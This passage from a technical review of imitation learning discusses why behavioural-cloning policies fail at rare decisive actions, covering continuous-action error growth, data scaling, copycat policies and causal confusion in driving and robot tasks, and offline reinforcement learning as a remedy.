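The argument from whole episodes applies only when a policy can match the expert's actions exactly. It can do so when the actions are discrete, such as a Minecraft agent's clicks or a language model's tokens. But a robot arm's commands are continuous, and a policy that outputs 0.3171 where the expert chose 0.3172 has not matched the expert. Even an excellent policy then has essentially zero probability of reproducing a whole episode.

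In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems in which disturbances die out quickly by themselves and experts whose actions vary smoothly with the situation. They proved that in some of these tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. As an illustration of exponential growth, a deviation that grows by 1% per step would be about 150,000 times its original size after 1,200 steps.

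The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations contain too little information for the learner to determine which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates well on the recorded data must therefore destabilize at least one of the systems, where its small errors then grow.

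More complex policies can avoid this result. With *action chunking*, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before choosing again. A *diffusion policy* produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it, so its randomness can vary with the situation. In a simulation of the difficult system, plain cloning with squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions helped further. But sending random commands or none at all eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system settled down by itself.

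More varied demonstrations can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's paths are sufficiently spread out. The learner then sees what to do on either side of the usual path. But if the system is unstable without control, some tasks cause exponential error for every method that learns only from demonstrations.

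These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues found no increase in the shortfall with longer episodes in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The theory shows that low error on recorded data does not guarantee that a robot will reach the point where it should close its gripper, but it does not show how often the robot will fail to reach that point.

### Do more data and larger models close the gap?

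If data are missing, collecting more should eventually lead the policy to take the decisive action, though much depends on what the additional data contain. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) trained a small driving policy on about 3.3 hours of demonstrations in the CARLA driving simulator. An automatic procedure collected 448 recordings and balanced them between left turns, right turns and driving straight at junctions.

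The balance did not carry over to individual training examples, which each covered a quarter of a second. Of 236,882 examples, 89% showed straight driving and only 2% showed any braking, because a 30-second recording of a turn is mostly the approach and the exit. Kieto also discarded examples that mixed turning and straight driving too evenly, which removed some of the moments when a turn begins.

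Further training helped the common case most. From the 10th of 53 passes through the data to the last few, the squared error on unseen moments of the same recordings fell by 57% for straight driving but by only 5% for left turns. The total validation loss roughly halved, while the policy's score for detecting turns rose only from 0.78 to 0.82 out of 1. Missing information may also have contributed. The route given to the policy always followed the first available branch at a junction, so it could contradict the turn the expert was about to make.

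Kieto reports that the policy nevertheless drove for hours on empty roads without a collision. An earlier policy, trained on about seven minutes of driving, had crashed in roughly one run in ten. These are informal observations. Kieto proposed but did not run a controlled comparison of 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of data. The study shows how rare a decisive moment can remain in a carefully balanced dataset, but not how much data would make up for this.

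Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* They trained driving policies on five datasets, each about twice the size of the previous one and with the same mix of scenarios, then tested them in the CARLA simulator. Success rose with every doubling, and difficult skills such as merging and giving way appeared only with the larger datasets. One policy learned to move aside for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which the version trained on less data had not learned to do. Overall success rose from 55.3% to 72.7% between those two versions.

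Because the mix stayed the same, the number of rare scenarios grew but their share of the data did not. This favors the view that the earlier policies had seen too few examples. But the team had already raised the share of rare scenarios in the mix, so the experiment does not show that ordinary driving data would work as well. The type of policy also mattered. Beyond about 8,000 training scenes, policies that predicted a single plan improved more slowly, while diffusion policies, which can represent several possible plans, kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

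The most explicit theory of how scale brings in rare skills concerns neural networks in general. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call *quanta*, and that each one is either learned or not. A network learns them in order of how much they reduce the loss. If each use saves about the same amount, this is the order of how often they are useful. The theory assumes that the *k*-th most frequent skill is useful in a fraction of examples *p*ₖ that falls off as a power of *k*, and that a network needs some minimum number of relevant examples, τ, to learn it. With *D* training examples, the network learns skill *k* if

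$$D\,p_k \ge \tau, \qquad p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A skill a thousand times rarer therefore needs a thousand times as much data. With enough data, the model eventually learns it, but it learns skills in order of frequency, not importance. If the limit is network size, more data will not teach the model to pour.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of very unequal frequency. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 had an even or odd sum. As the researchers increased the data from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the network learned more subtasks, roughly from the most to the least frequent. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

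Real language models fit the theory less well. In Pythia, a series of language models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces, and they suggest that skills may depend on each other.

Later work also links frequency to the order of learning, but suggests that frequency isn't the only factor. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that language models learn rare tokens substantially later than common ones. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 equally complex subtasks and found a correlation of −0.80 between a subtask's frequency and how late the network learned it. When some subtasks built on others, difficulty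 also mattered. A network can learn a rare skill early if it already has the parts that skill needs.

Kunstner and colleagues' comparison of optimizers indicated that the delay need not be proportional to rarity either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, so it learns a rare skill once it has learned the earlier ones rather than after a delay proportional to the skill's rarity.

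Model size also matters, independently of the data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports an experiment that mixed unusual tasks, including comparison and modular addition, into pretraining text at controlled frequencies. Larger models learned the rare tasks, but smaller ones did not. Because the frequencies were controlled, the difference cannot come from larger models having seen a greater share of relevant text. The result is consistent with small models failing on rare tasks partly because they lack capacity.

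A model that has learned everything else may also need very few examples of the rare action. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained models on chess but withheld the correct answers for positions in which the king was in check, then restored them at different points in training. Models that got the answers back early learned to handle check only once their loss on the rest of the material had fallen to a certain level. In Othello, a player with no legal move must pass, and models with no previous training on this rule learned it within about eight parameter updates once training on it began. Training on filler may therefore help a policy learn from fewer examples of pouring, because it has already learned to recognize ledges, buckets and water. In both games, though, the position on the board shows when the rule applies.

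If the policy cannot see what prompted the expert to act, as in the 100-step example, a larger model trained on more demonstrations will estimate the 1% probability of acting more precisely but still act at the wrong time. A robot-arm study that increased the number of demonstrations from 12 to 200 directly tests whether more data overcomes such pauses.

A policy can also receive the right information and use the wrong part of it. In Holtz and colleagues' experiments, 19% of their best policy's failed runs involved running a red light, sometimes after pedestrians had finished crossing. In another experiment, they kept the training data the same but gave the policy a coarser map of its surroundings and hid the far edges. Its success rate rose from 36% to 57%, while its average error on recorded drives barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 meters. They suspect that the policy with the detailed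 map had memorized landmarks that happened to coincide with the expert's actions.

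## Third explanation: the learner copies the previous action

Demonstrators rarely change actions from one tenth of a second to the next, so a policy can predict most of a recording by repeating the previous action. A policy that mainly does this is called a *copycat policy*. It fits the recordings closely but fails when the demonstrator does something new, which is often when the decisive action occurs.

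### A car that waits at a red light

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a car that can only brake or use the throttle. The driver brakes at a red light and switches to the throttle when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts every step correctly except the switch, but if it controlled the car, it would keep braking after the light turned green.

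On the recording, the policy copies the driver's previous action. It misses the switch from brake to throttle, but one step later the driver's previous action is the throttle, so the policy is right again. When the policy drives the car itself, it copies its own previous action. It braked at the last step, so it brakes again, and a single error lasts for the rest of the drive.

Training favors copying because repeating the previous action can remove most of the loss. Suppose a recording has 600 steps, the first half braking and the second half driving. A policy that gives each action a probability of one half at every step has a log loss of 0.69 nats per step, or 416 in total. One that predicts the previous action will continue, with a 1 in 600 chance of a switch, has a total loss of about 7.4 nats. Copying therefore removes 98% of the loss before the policy has learned anything about traffic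 lights, and learning about them can reduce the loss by at most another 7.4 nats.

As long as the light is visible, the policy with the lowest loss still responds to it, although training can stall at copying before it finds that policy. If the camera doesn't show what prompted the driver to act, copying with a small chance of switching may be the best the policy can do. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a network can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying its input. Copying is then the exact solution to the imitation problem, so more data can't remove it.

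Wen and colleagues propose that copying arises only when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from what it observes. The policy doesn't have to be given those actions directly, because two successive camera frames show whether the car was moving. The BASALT starter agent saw only single frames, which reveal little about what a player had just been doing, so copying was probably not its main problem.

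### A stopped car stays stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) found a similar failure in the CARLA simulator. In its NoCrash benchmark, a car must complete 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. An episode fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. Some tests use the town and weather from training, and others use a new town and new weather.

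The policy received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. It received no earlier frames, but the speed provided much of the same information. When a car in the training data was stopped, it nearly always stayed stopped at the next step, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*. The policy stopped too often and had difficulty starting again.

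Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They then trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data, and most of the best results came from the policies trained on 10 hours. They attribute this to bias in the dataset. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so additional hours add little that is new.

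This result is evidence against simply collecting more demonstrations, but it doesn't show that more data always makes copying worse. All the recordings came from one small simulated town. Holtz and colleagues found no such decline with larger datasets that kept rare scenarios overrepresented.

To reduce the inertia problem, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This pushes the visual part of the network to represent cues such as open road and the state of a traffic light, so that the policy depends less on the speed it receives as an input. Success improved in every setting:

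| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, without → with speed prediction | New town and weather, without → with speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92% → 97% | 66% → 90% |
| Regular | 72% → 83% | 54% → 56% |
| Dense | 28% → 42% | 13% → 24% |

The gain in regular traffic in the new town is no larger than the variation between runs. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that failed to restart, and they call the method "not a final solution".

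### More information, worse performance

The inertia problem is a case of *causal confusion*, in which a policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When this policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, and it doesn't brake while the light is off. Without a view of the dashboard, a policy has to learn to respond to pedestrians, and it drives better.

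To test the effect, the researchers gave policies the previous action as an extra input in five simple tasks, including MountainCar (a car must get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot hops) and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but did not see the previous action. Both groups reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. With more demonstrations, the comparison policies approached the expert's performance. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the comparison policies but played worse.

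De Haan and colleagues added the misleading input themselves, but they also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V where the extra input, the car's recent path, was a natural one. The policy with this history predicted recorded driving better than the one without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When driving, however, it went only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the number varied greatly between runs.

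Wen and colleagues looked for copying in policies that had to infer the previous action. They trained imitators to control six simulated robots from the joint positions at the last two steps, without velocities. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. This was true in all six tasks, and the prediction error was 3 times smaller than the expert's for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 38 times smaller for a humanoid. The more predictable policies also tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never moved from rest, a failure that also occurs in robot arms.

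A robot that gets stuck for any reason will behave predictably, so predictable actions don't prove that it is copying. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested for copying more directly in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. They took moments when a car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, then replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to have been standing still, but the current frame was unchanged and gave it no reason to stop. An ordinary policy trained on past frames still switched to stopping in 41% of cases.

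Researchers disagree about what to call the problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, at least one earlier work attributes it not to causal confusion but to covariate shift driven by feedback, the kind Ross and Bagnell analyzed. The two accounts overlap in the red-light example, where the previous action predicts the next one well while the expert is driving but stops being useful once the policy is in control. They suggest different remedies, since a misleading input can be removed, whereas feedback calls for training data from situations the policy has reached itself.

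### Hiding the past

The simplest remedy is to give the policy only the current observation, but this also removes information it needs, such as how fast other cars are moving. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments on NoCrash, where policies did not receive their own car's speed, a single-frame policy completed far fewer routes than one with six past frames, even though the policy with past frames often copied its previous action.

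De Haan and colleagues instead used trial runs to choose which inputs to hide. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act with any combination of them. They then ran it with different inputs hidden and kept the combination that earned the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this method correctly excluded the previous action within tens of episodes. It works only if someone can score the attempts, so it requires more than demonstrations.

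Wen and colleagues' method needs only the demonstrations. One part of the policy compresses recent observations into an internal summary, and another part chooses the action from it. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the summary, while the first part learns to make this difficult. The correct next action is usually the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the next action. Because this already gives it whatever the two actions have in common, training removes only information specific to the previous action from the summary. The full method also penalizes unnecessary information in the summary.

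The average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, where the expert scored 2,428. The humanoid hardly improved and stayed far below its expert. Performance again improved while prediction got worse. In Hopper, the adversary alone raised the error in predicting the expert's next action more than tenfold, yet the reward more than doubled.

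These policies received joint positions. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement with camera images, which is partly why Chuang and colleagues developed their method. Their method uses two networks. The memory network receives the past frames and learns to predict the *residual*, the change from the previous action to the current one. The policy network receives only the current frame and the memory network's internal features, *m*ₜ. Training the policy network does not change how the memory network computes these features.

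Predicting the residual makes sense because the memory should contribute what the previous action doesn't already reveal. Information theory measures this contribution as *I*(*m*ₜ; *a*ₜ | *a*ₜ₋₁), the information that the memory gives about the current action once the previous one is known. With *r*ₜ for the residual and *H* for uncertainty, Chuang and colleagues prove that

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \ge H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

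The first term on the right doesn't depend on the memory network, so training can raise this lower bound by making the residual easier to predict from the memory. Repeating the last action doesn't help, because it means predicting a residual of zero at every step, including the step where the car should start.

The table gives the number of successful episodes on 25 routes in four kinds of weather, all in the training town:

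| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Past frames included | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Past frames randomly dropped in training | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| Adversarial removal of the previous action | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Residual prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 |

Residual prediction also did better than giving extra weight to steps where the action changes, which scored 41.9 in dense traffic. In the frozen-history test, residual prediction reduced the share of unnecessary stops from 41% to 16%.

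One of Chuang and colleagues' comparisons complicates their explanation. They retrained the memory network to predict the previous action, the information it was supposed to leave out. The resulting policy still scored 47.0 in dense traffic, compared with 52.0 for the full method and 34.1 for the ordinary policy. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from separating the memory from the policy rather than from removing the previous action.

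### Copying in recent driving systems

Benchmarks can hide copying if the recorded driving is too simple. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the relatively simple scenes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, lead planners to underuse what their sensors detect. On such data, a small network that relies on the car's own motion can outperform much more complex systems.

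Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a closed-loop benchmark to prevent this. They took 3,888 scenes of real driving from the Waymo Open Dataset and kept the first second of each. They then added other destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, for a total of about 9,100 cases. The same first second could now lead to several destinations, so extending the car's recent motion would no longer be enough. An imitation-based planner reached 51% of the destinations in the original set but only 21% in the enlarged set.

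Much of this drop probably has a simpler cause. The planner was given the map and the recent movements of the car and other road users, but not the destination. It reached 51% of 3,888 destinations, or about 2,000, and 21% of the larger set, or about 1,900. These similar counts are roughly what a planner would achieve if it drove the same way whatever the destination. A fairer version, which always chose the predicted path that ended nearest the destination, reached 31%. This is still low, which suggests that the predicted paths often did not include the required turn.

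Zhou and colleagues then combined the planner's features with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on rewards from its own attempts. They told this version its destination, which it reached 50% of the time. But it collided in 22% of cases, compared with 16% for the fairer imitation planner, and drove off the road in 27%, compared with 9%. Reinforcement learning without the imitation features reached only 4% of destinations.

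Copying was still a practical concern in November 2026. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents an open recipe for training a driving policy on about 1,800 hours of public data and names the copycat problem as one of two key challenges. It describes copying as mainly a matter of speed. In ordinary driving, current speed largely predicts future speed, so a policy that relies on it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

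KE:SAI tries to prevent shortcuts by withholding the inputs that make them possible until later in training. The network first learns to interpret camera images without the car's speed or the route points. The second stage adds a planner that receives the speed, and the third adds the route points, though three quarters of the training examples in that stage still omit them. The policy also receives one camera frame from a second earlier, because a single frame doesn't show motion. The finished policy performs about as well as the best comparable imitation policies on six benchmarks. With the same computing budget, delaying the route points worked better than giving them to the planner from the start. This supports the general approach but doesn't isolate the effect of delaying the speed.

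### Policies that use the past too little

Some recent robot policies have the opposite problem, in that their actions are less predictable from the previous action than the expert's are. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured predictability much as Wen and colleagues had. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, then divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's, as they would be if the policy were copying. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained by regression, which output a single best estimate, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, even though they received 16 steps of history.

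Torne and colleagues' remedy is *past-token prediction*, which trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. This brought the ratio close to the expert's and raised the success rate. They also tested real robots on four tasks that required memory, such as delivering exactly two scoops or replacing an old mug with a new one. Policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average, often because they miscounted or moved the wrong object. Ordinary diffusion policies with history almost always failed on three of the four tasks, often because they fumbled the grasp. Policies trained with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average.

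It is unclear how much of this gain came from predicting past actions. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that policies trained to predict past actions did not always improve with longer histories. Torne and colleagues had also frozen the visual part of the network after training it on short histories, believing that this saved computing time without affecting performance. In the 2026 experiments, freezing contributed to success in most tasks, with or without past-action prediction.

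The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if the ratio is read as a measure of how closely a policy's actions follow from one another, not of what the policy bases them on. A regression policy averages over the plausible actions, so it tends to behave smoothly. A diffusion policy draws one plausible action at random, and its movements will look erratic if each draw comes from a different strategy. Either policy could still be missing the useful part of the history, such as how many scoops it has delivered. The ratio is also an average over all steps, so a policy could match the expert's ratio and still fail to start at the green light.

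The remedies also conflict less than they seem to, because a network can represent its recent actions without basing its next action mainly on them. Torne and colleagues improved policies by having them predict past actions, and Chuang and colleagues' memory network helped even when it also predicted past actions. Codevilla and colleagues had their network predict the car's current speed.

A direct test would be to train regression and diffusion policies on the same demonstrations, apply the frozen-history test to both, and compare how often each changes its action when the expert does. If only the regression policies failed, the regression loss would largely explain the copying. KE:SAI's recipe gives some reason to doubt that explanation, since its planner is a diffusion model and the group still treats the car's speed as a shortcut to guard against.

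## Fourth explanation: decisive actions can only be learned from outcomes

Even with more demonstrations, better sensors and a policy that ignores its own last action, a learner would see only what players did, not what would have happened if they had done something else. Suppose that in 100 recordings of players successfully making a waterfall, every player looks around at the top of the hill and then empties the bucket. A learner that knows only the actions cannot tell which of the two the waterfall depended on. Twenty failed attempts in which players looked around but kept the water would show that it depended on emptying the bucket.

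Reinforcement learning supplies this kind of information through a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. *Offline* reinforcement learning learns only from recorded attempts labeled with rewards. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked when offline reinforcement learning does better than cloning even if every recording comes from an expert.

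### Where the choice of action matters

Their answer depends on *critical states*, situations in which only a few of the available actions lead to a good outcome. A robot arm can approach an object along many paths, but it must grasp the object carefully or it will drop it. An agent can cross a wide room in many ways but has to line up with a narrow doorway. On a path along a cliff edge, every state is critical because one wrong step ends the episode.

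Formally, a state *s* is non-critical if a large set of actions *a* satisfies

$$\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{H}$$

and every other action is worse than the best one by roughly the same amount, Δ(*s*). Here *Q**(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward after taking action *a* and then acting as well as possible. *H* is the effective length of the task. It equals 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ makes a reward that arrives one step later worth γ times as much. Because the tolerance is ε/*H* per step, a policy that settles for a good-enough action at every step loses only about ε in total.

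The waterfall does not fit this definition well. If the discount factor γ is 0.999 and a waterfall is worth 1, pouring now is worth 1, and waiting one step before pouring is worth 0.999. The difference is only 0.001, so the ledge barely counts as critical at any step. Yet a policy that waits at every step never builds a waterfall. A learner that relies on estimated values has to detect that small difference.

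### What rewards add in theory

Kumar and colleagues first bound the shortfall of cloning, assuming that an episode's total reward is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

|*S*| is again the number of distinct states, but *N* now counts recorded steps. *C** measures how well the recordings cover what the best policy does, and equals 1 if they come from that policy. The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first does not, because cloning aims to match the recorded behavior, including its mistakes. With an *H* of 1,000, a *C** of just 1.001 makes the first term 0.5.

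For a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning, which gives low value estimates to actions that are rare in the data, the corresponding bound falls to zero as the data grow, even if *C** is above 1. But if the recordings come from a perfect expert, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about |*S*|*H*/*N*, and cloning already achieves this. Reward labels then offer no advantage in the worst case, because neither method has data from states the expert never visited.

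The result about critical states applies when the recordings are nearly optimal, with *C** above 1 by about 1/*N*, and critical states make up at most 1/*H* of the states any policy visits, or about one per episode. Under these conditions, a form of offline reinforcement learning that stays close to the recorded behavior does at least as well as cloning, up to constant factors, and can do better.

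The advantage comes from the non-critical states. Suppose that players crossing an open hillside take a poor step 1% of the time. A policy that copies them perfectly has an 87% chance of taking at least one poor step in 200. A learner with a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come, can see that such steps lead to worse results and drop them. It also doesn't need to predict filler, which accounted for nearly all the cloning loss in the 1,200-step episode. (Methods that keep the policy close to the recordings bring some of that burden back.)

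In the proof, the two methods do equally well at the critical states. So in the waterfall task, the proven advantage would help an agent reach the ledge but not help it pour. The proof also assumes that the data include every action a minimum number of times in every state. Eighty successful demonstrations cannot meet that condition, because someone would also have to record players standing at ledges and failing to pour.

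### Tests on expert and imperfect data

Kumar and colleagues first tested small grid worlds, ranging from one with a single critical state to a cliff walk in which every state was critical. Cloning did best on data from the optimal policy. Offline reinforcement learning did much better than cloning when the expert's recordings began from different starting positions than the test, and its lead grew as the team mixed in random behavior. Having few critical states therefore did not make rewards useful when the demonstrations were perfect.

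The team then compared the methods on simulated robot tasks, using conservative Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. The table gives success rates in percent. The noisy data came from a scripted expert that made errors and sometimes failed. All the datasets for a task were the same size.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned offline RL, expert data | Tuned offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
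|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

With rewards but no tuning, the algorithm did no better than cloning overall. Tuning it produced a clear gain without any new attempts, and replacing perfect demonstrations with imperfect ones produced a much larger gain. That larger gain is the study's best evidence for the fourth explanation, because failed attempts show the learner what happens when the grasp goes wrong. But they also show it more varied situations, so the second explanation would predict some improvement too.

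Results were less favorable to offline reinforcement learning when people supplied the demonstrations, as they did for BASALT. In tests with a simulated robot hand, tuned offline reinforcement learning scored 78.1% at hammering, 74.1% at turning a pen, and 79.1% at opening a door. Cloning scored 71.0%, 73.0%, and 86.3% on the same tasks. With three training runs per method, most of these differences are within the uncertainty. Both methods scored zero at moving an object to a target.

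Across seven Atari games, the tuned algorithm did better than cloning on the same expert data, and better still on noisy data. Kumar and colleagues also tried a simpler reward-based method that estimates the value of the recorded behavior and improves on it once. On the noisy data, it did significantly worse than full offline reinforcement learning because, according to their theory, several rounds of improvement are needed when the recordings seldom contain the best actions.

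### Rewards for avoiding crashes

Driving is a natural test because crashes are rare and a program can detect them. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies at Waymo, a self-driving car company, on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their method maximized a weighted sum of reward and imitation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

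The first expectation is over the policy's own simulated driving, and the second is over the recordings. The reward *R* penalized the car only for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge, or for leaving the road, so the policy had to learn the rest of good driving by imitation.

A separate model ranked ten-second scenes by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. All the policies below trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and its progress is the distance it covers relative to the human driver.

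| Method | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Progress in all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with simulated practice, no reward | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method cut failures in the hardest scenes by more than half compared with cloning. About half of that improvement came from practice without any reward, which let the policy learn from situations it had reached itself, and this supports drift as an explanation. The reward helped mainly in the rare, dangerous scenes, and across all scenes the method without it did about as well. The reward also made the car more hesitant. In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues found that a small bonus for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly reducing safety.

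The simulator may have distorted these results. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so a car that slowed down more than the original driver could be hit from behind. The team examined 40 failures of each policy and found 15 collisions of this general kind for the combined policy, compared with 6 for imitation with practice. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replayed traffic insufficient for this reason. The company now uses simulations in which traffic reacts to the car, both to find rare events and to make reinforcement learning possible.

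In *DriveZero*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Xiaomi went further and used no human trajectories as training targets. They trained a "teacher" policy from random weights by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, taking only the starting scenes and destinations from recorded drives. The teacher was penalized for collisions and for leaving the road, and received a bonus for reaching its goal. At each step it also received a small reward equal to the product of six scores, including comfort, speed and time to collision, so a zero on any score made that reward zero.

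Sudden braking by the car in front is rare in recorded driving, so the team added it to the simulations. At the start of each simulation, every vehicle close ahead had a 3% chance of becoming a candidate for emergency braking, and each candidate then had a 5% chance of braking at every fifth of a second. The policy could therefore practice a rare decisive action many times. Because the training included far more emergencies than ordinary recordings do, it is hard to credit the reward alone for the policy's performance.

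On a set of difficult scenes from nuPlan, a driving benchmark, the teacher scored 90.0 out of 100, compared with 86.0 for replaying what the human driver did. The teacher received the exact positions of everything around it, which a real car doesn't have. So He and colleagues trained a camera-based student to imitate the teacher's trajectories. The student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with extra simulated scenes.

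One experiment tested whether a smaller student learned better from the teacher's driving than from human driving. The student scored 93.9 when trained on human trajectories and 93.6 when trained on the teacher's. It surpassed the human-trained version, with 94.4, only when its training also included the teacher's drives to other destinations from the same scenes. The gain therefore came from generating new demonstrations, which a recording of one drive cannot provide. Every version of the student also learned to rank its own proposed paths by the components of the NAVSIM score, so all of them had some information about outcomes.

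### Better predictions, worse driving

If recordings omit what matters for a task, a policy can get better at predicting the recordings without getting better at the task. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared prediction error with driving performance in a simulator and proposed measures that tracked driving performance over 60% better than mean squared error did.

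*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven planners on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. UniAD had the smallest distance from the human path, 0.73 meters, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, 65.9, with a distance of 0.92 meters. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with seven planners. Recalculating it from the published figures gives −0.14.

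Measures that include consequences correlated better with closed-loop driving. Across eight planners, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. But the safest of the eight ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute these rankings to penalties for driving too slowly.

They also cite a result from Waymo that favors the second explanation. Among policies with the same type of architecture, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together predictably as data and computing power increased. The relationship did not hold only when comparing different architectures. An engineer may therefore learn something from prediction error when scaling up one design, but may pick the worse driver when using it to choose between designs.

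*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the mismatch partly to drift and to tests that penalize valid alternatives to the expert's actions. It adds that open-loop tests typically leave out traffic violations and other road users' reactions, and that closed-loop results depend on the controller that carries out the plan, the simulator's physics and chance. Several of these causes, including drift, are unrelated to missing information about outcomes, so the mismatch alone does not show that a policy needs rewards.

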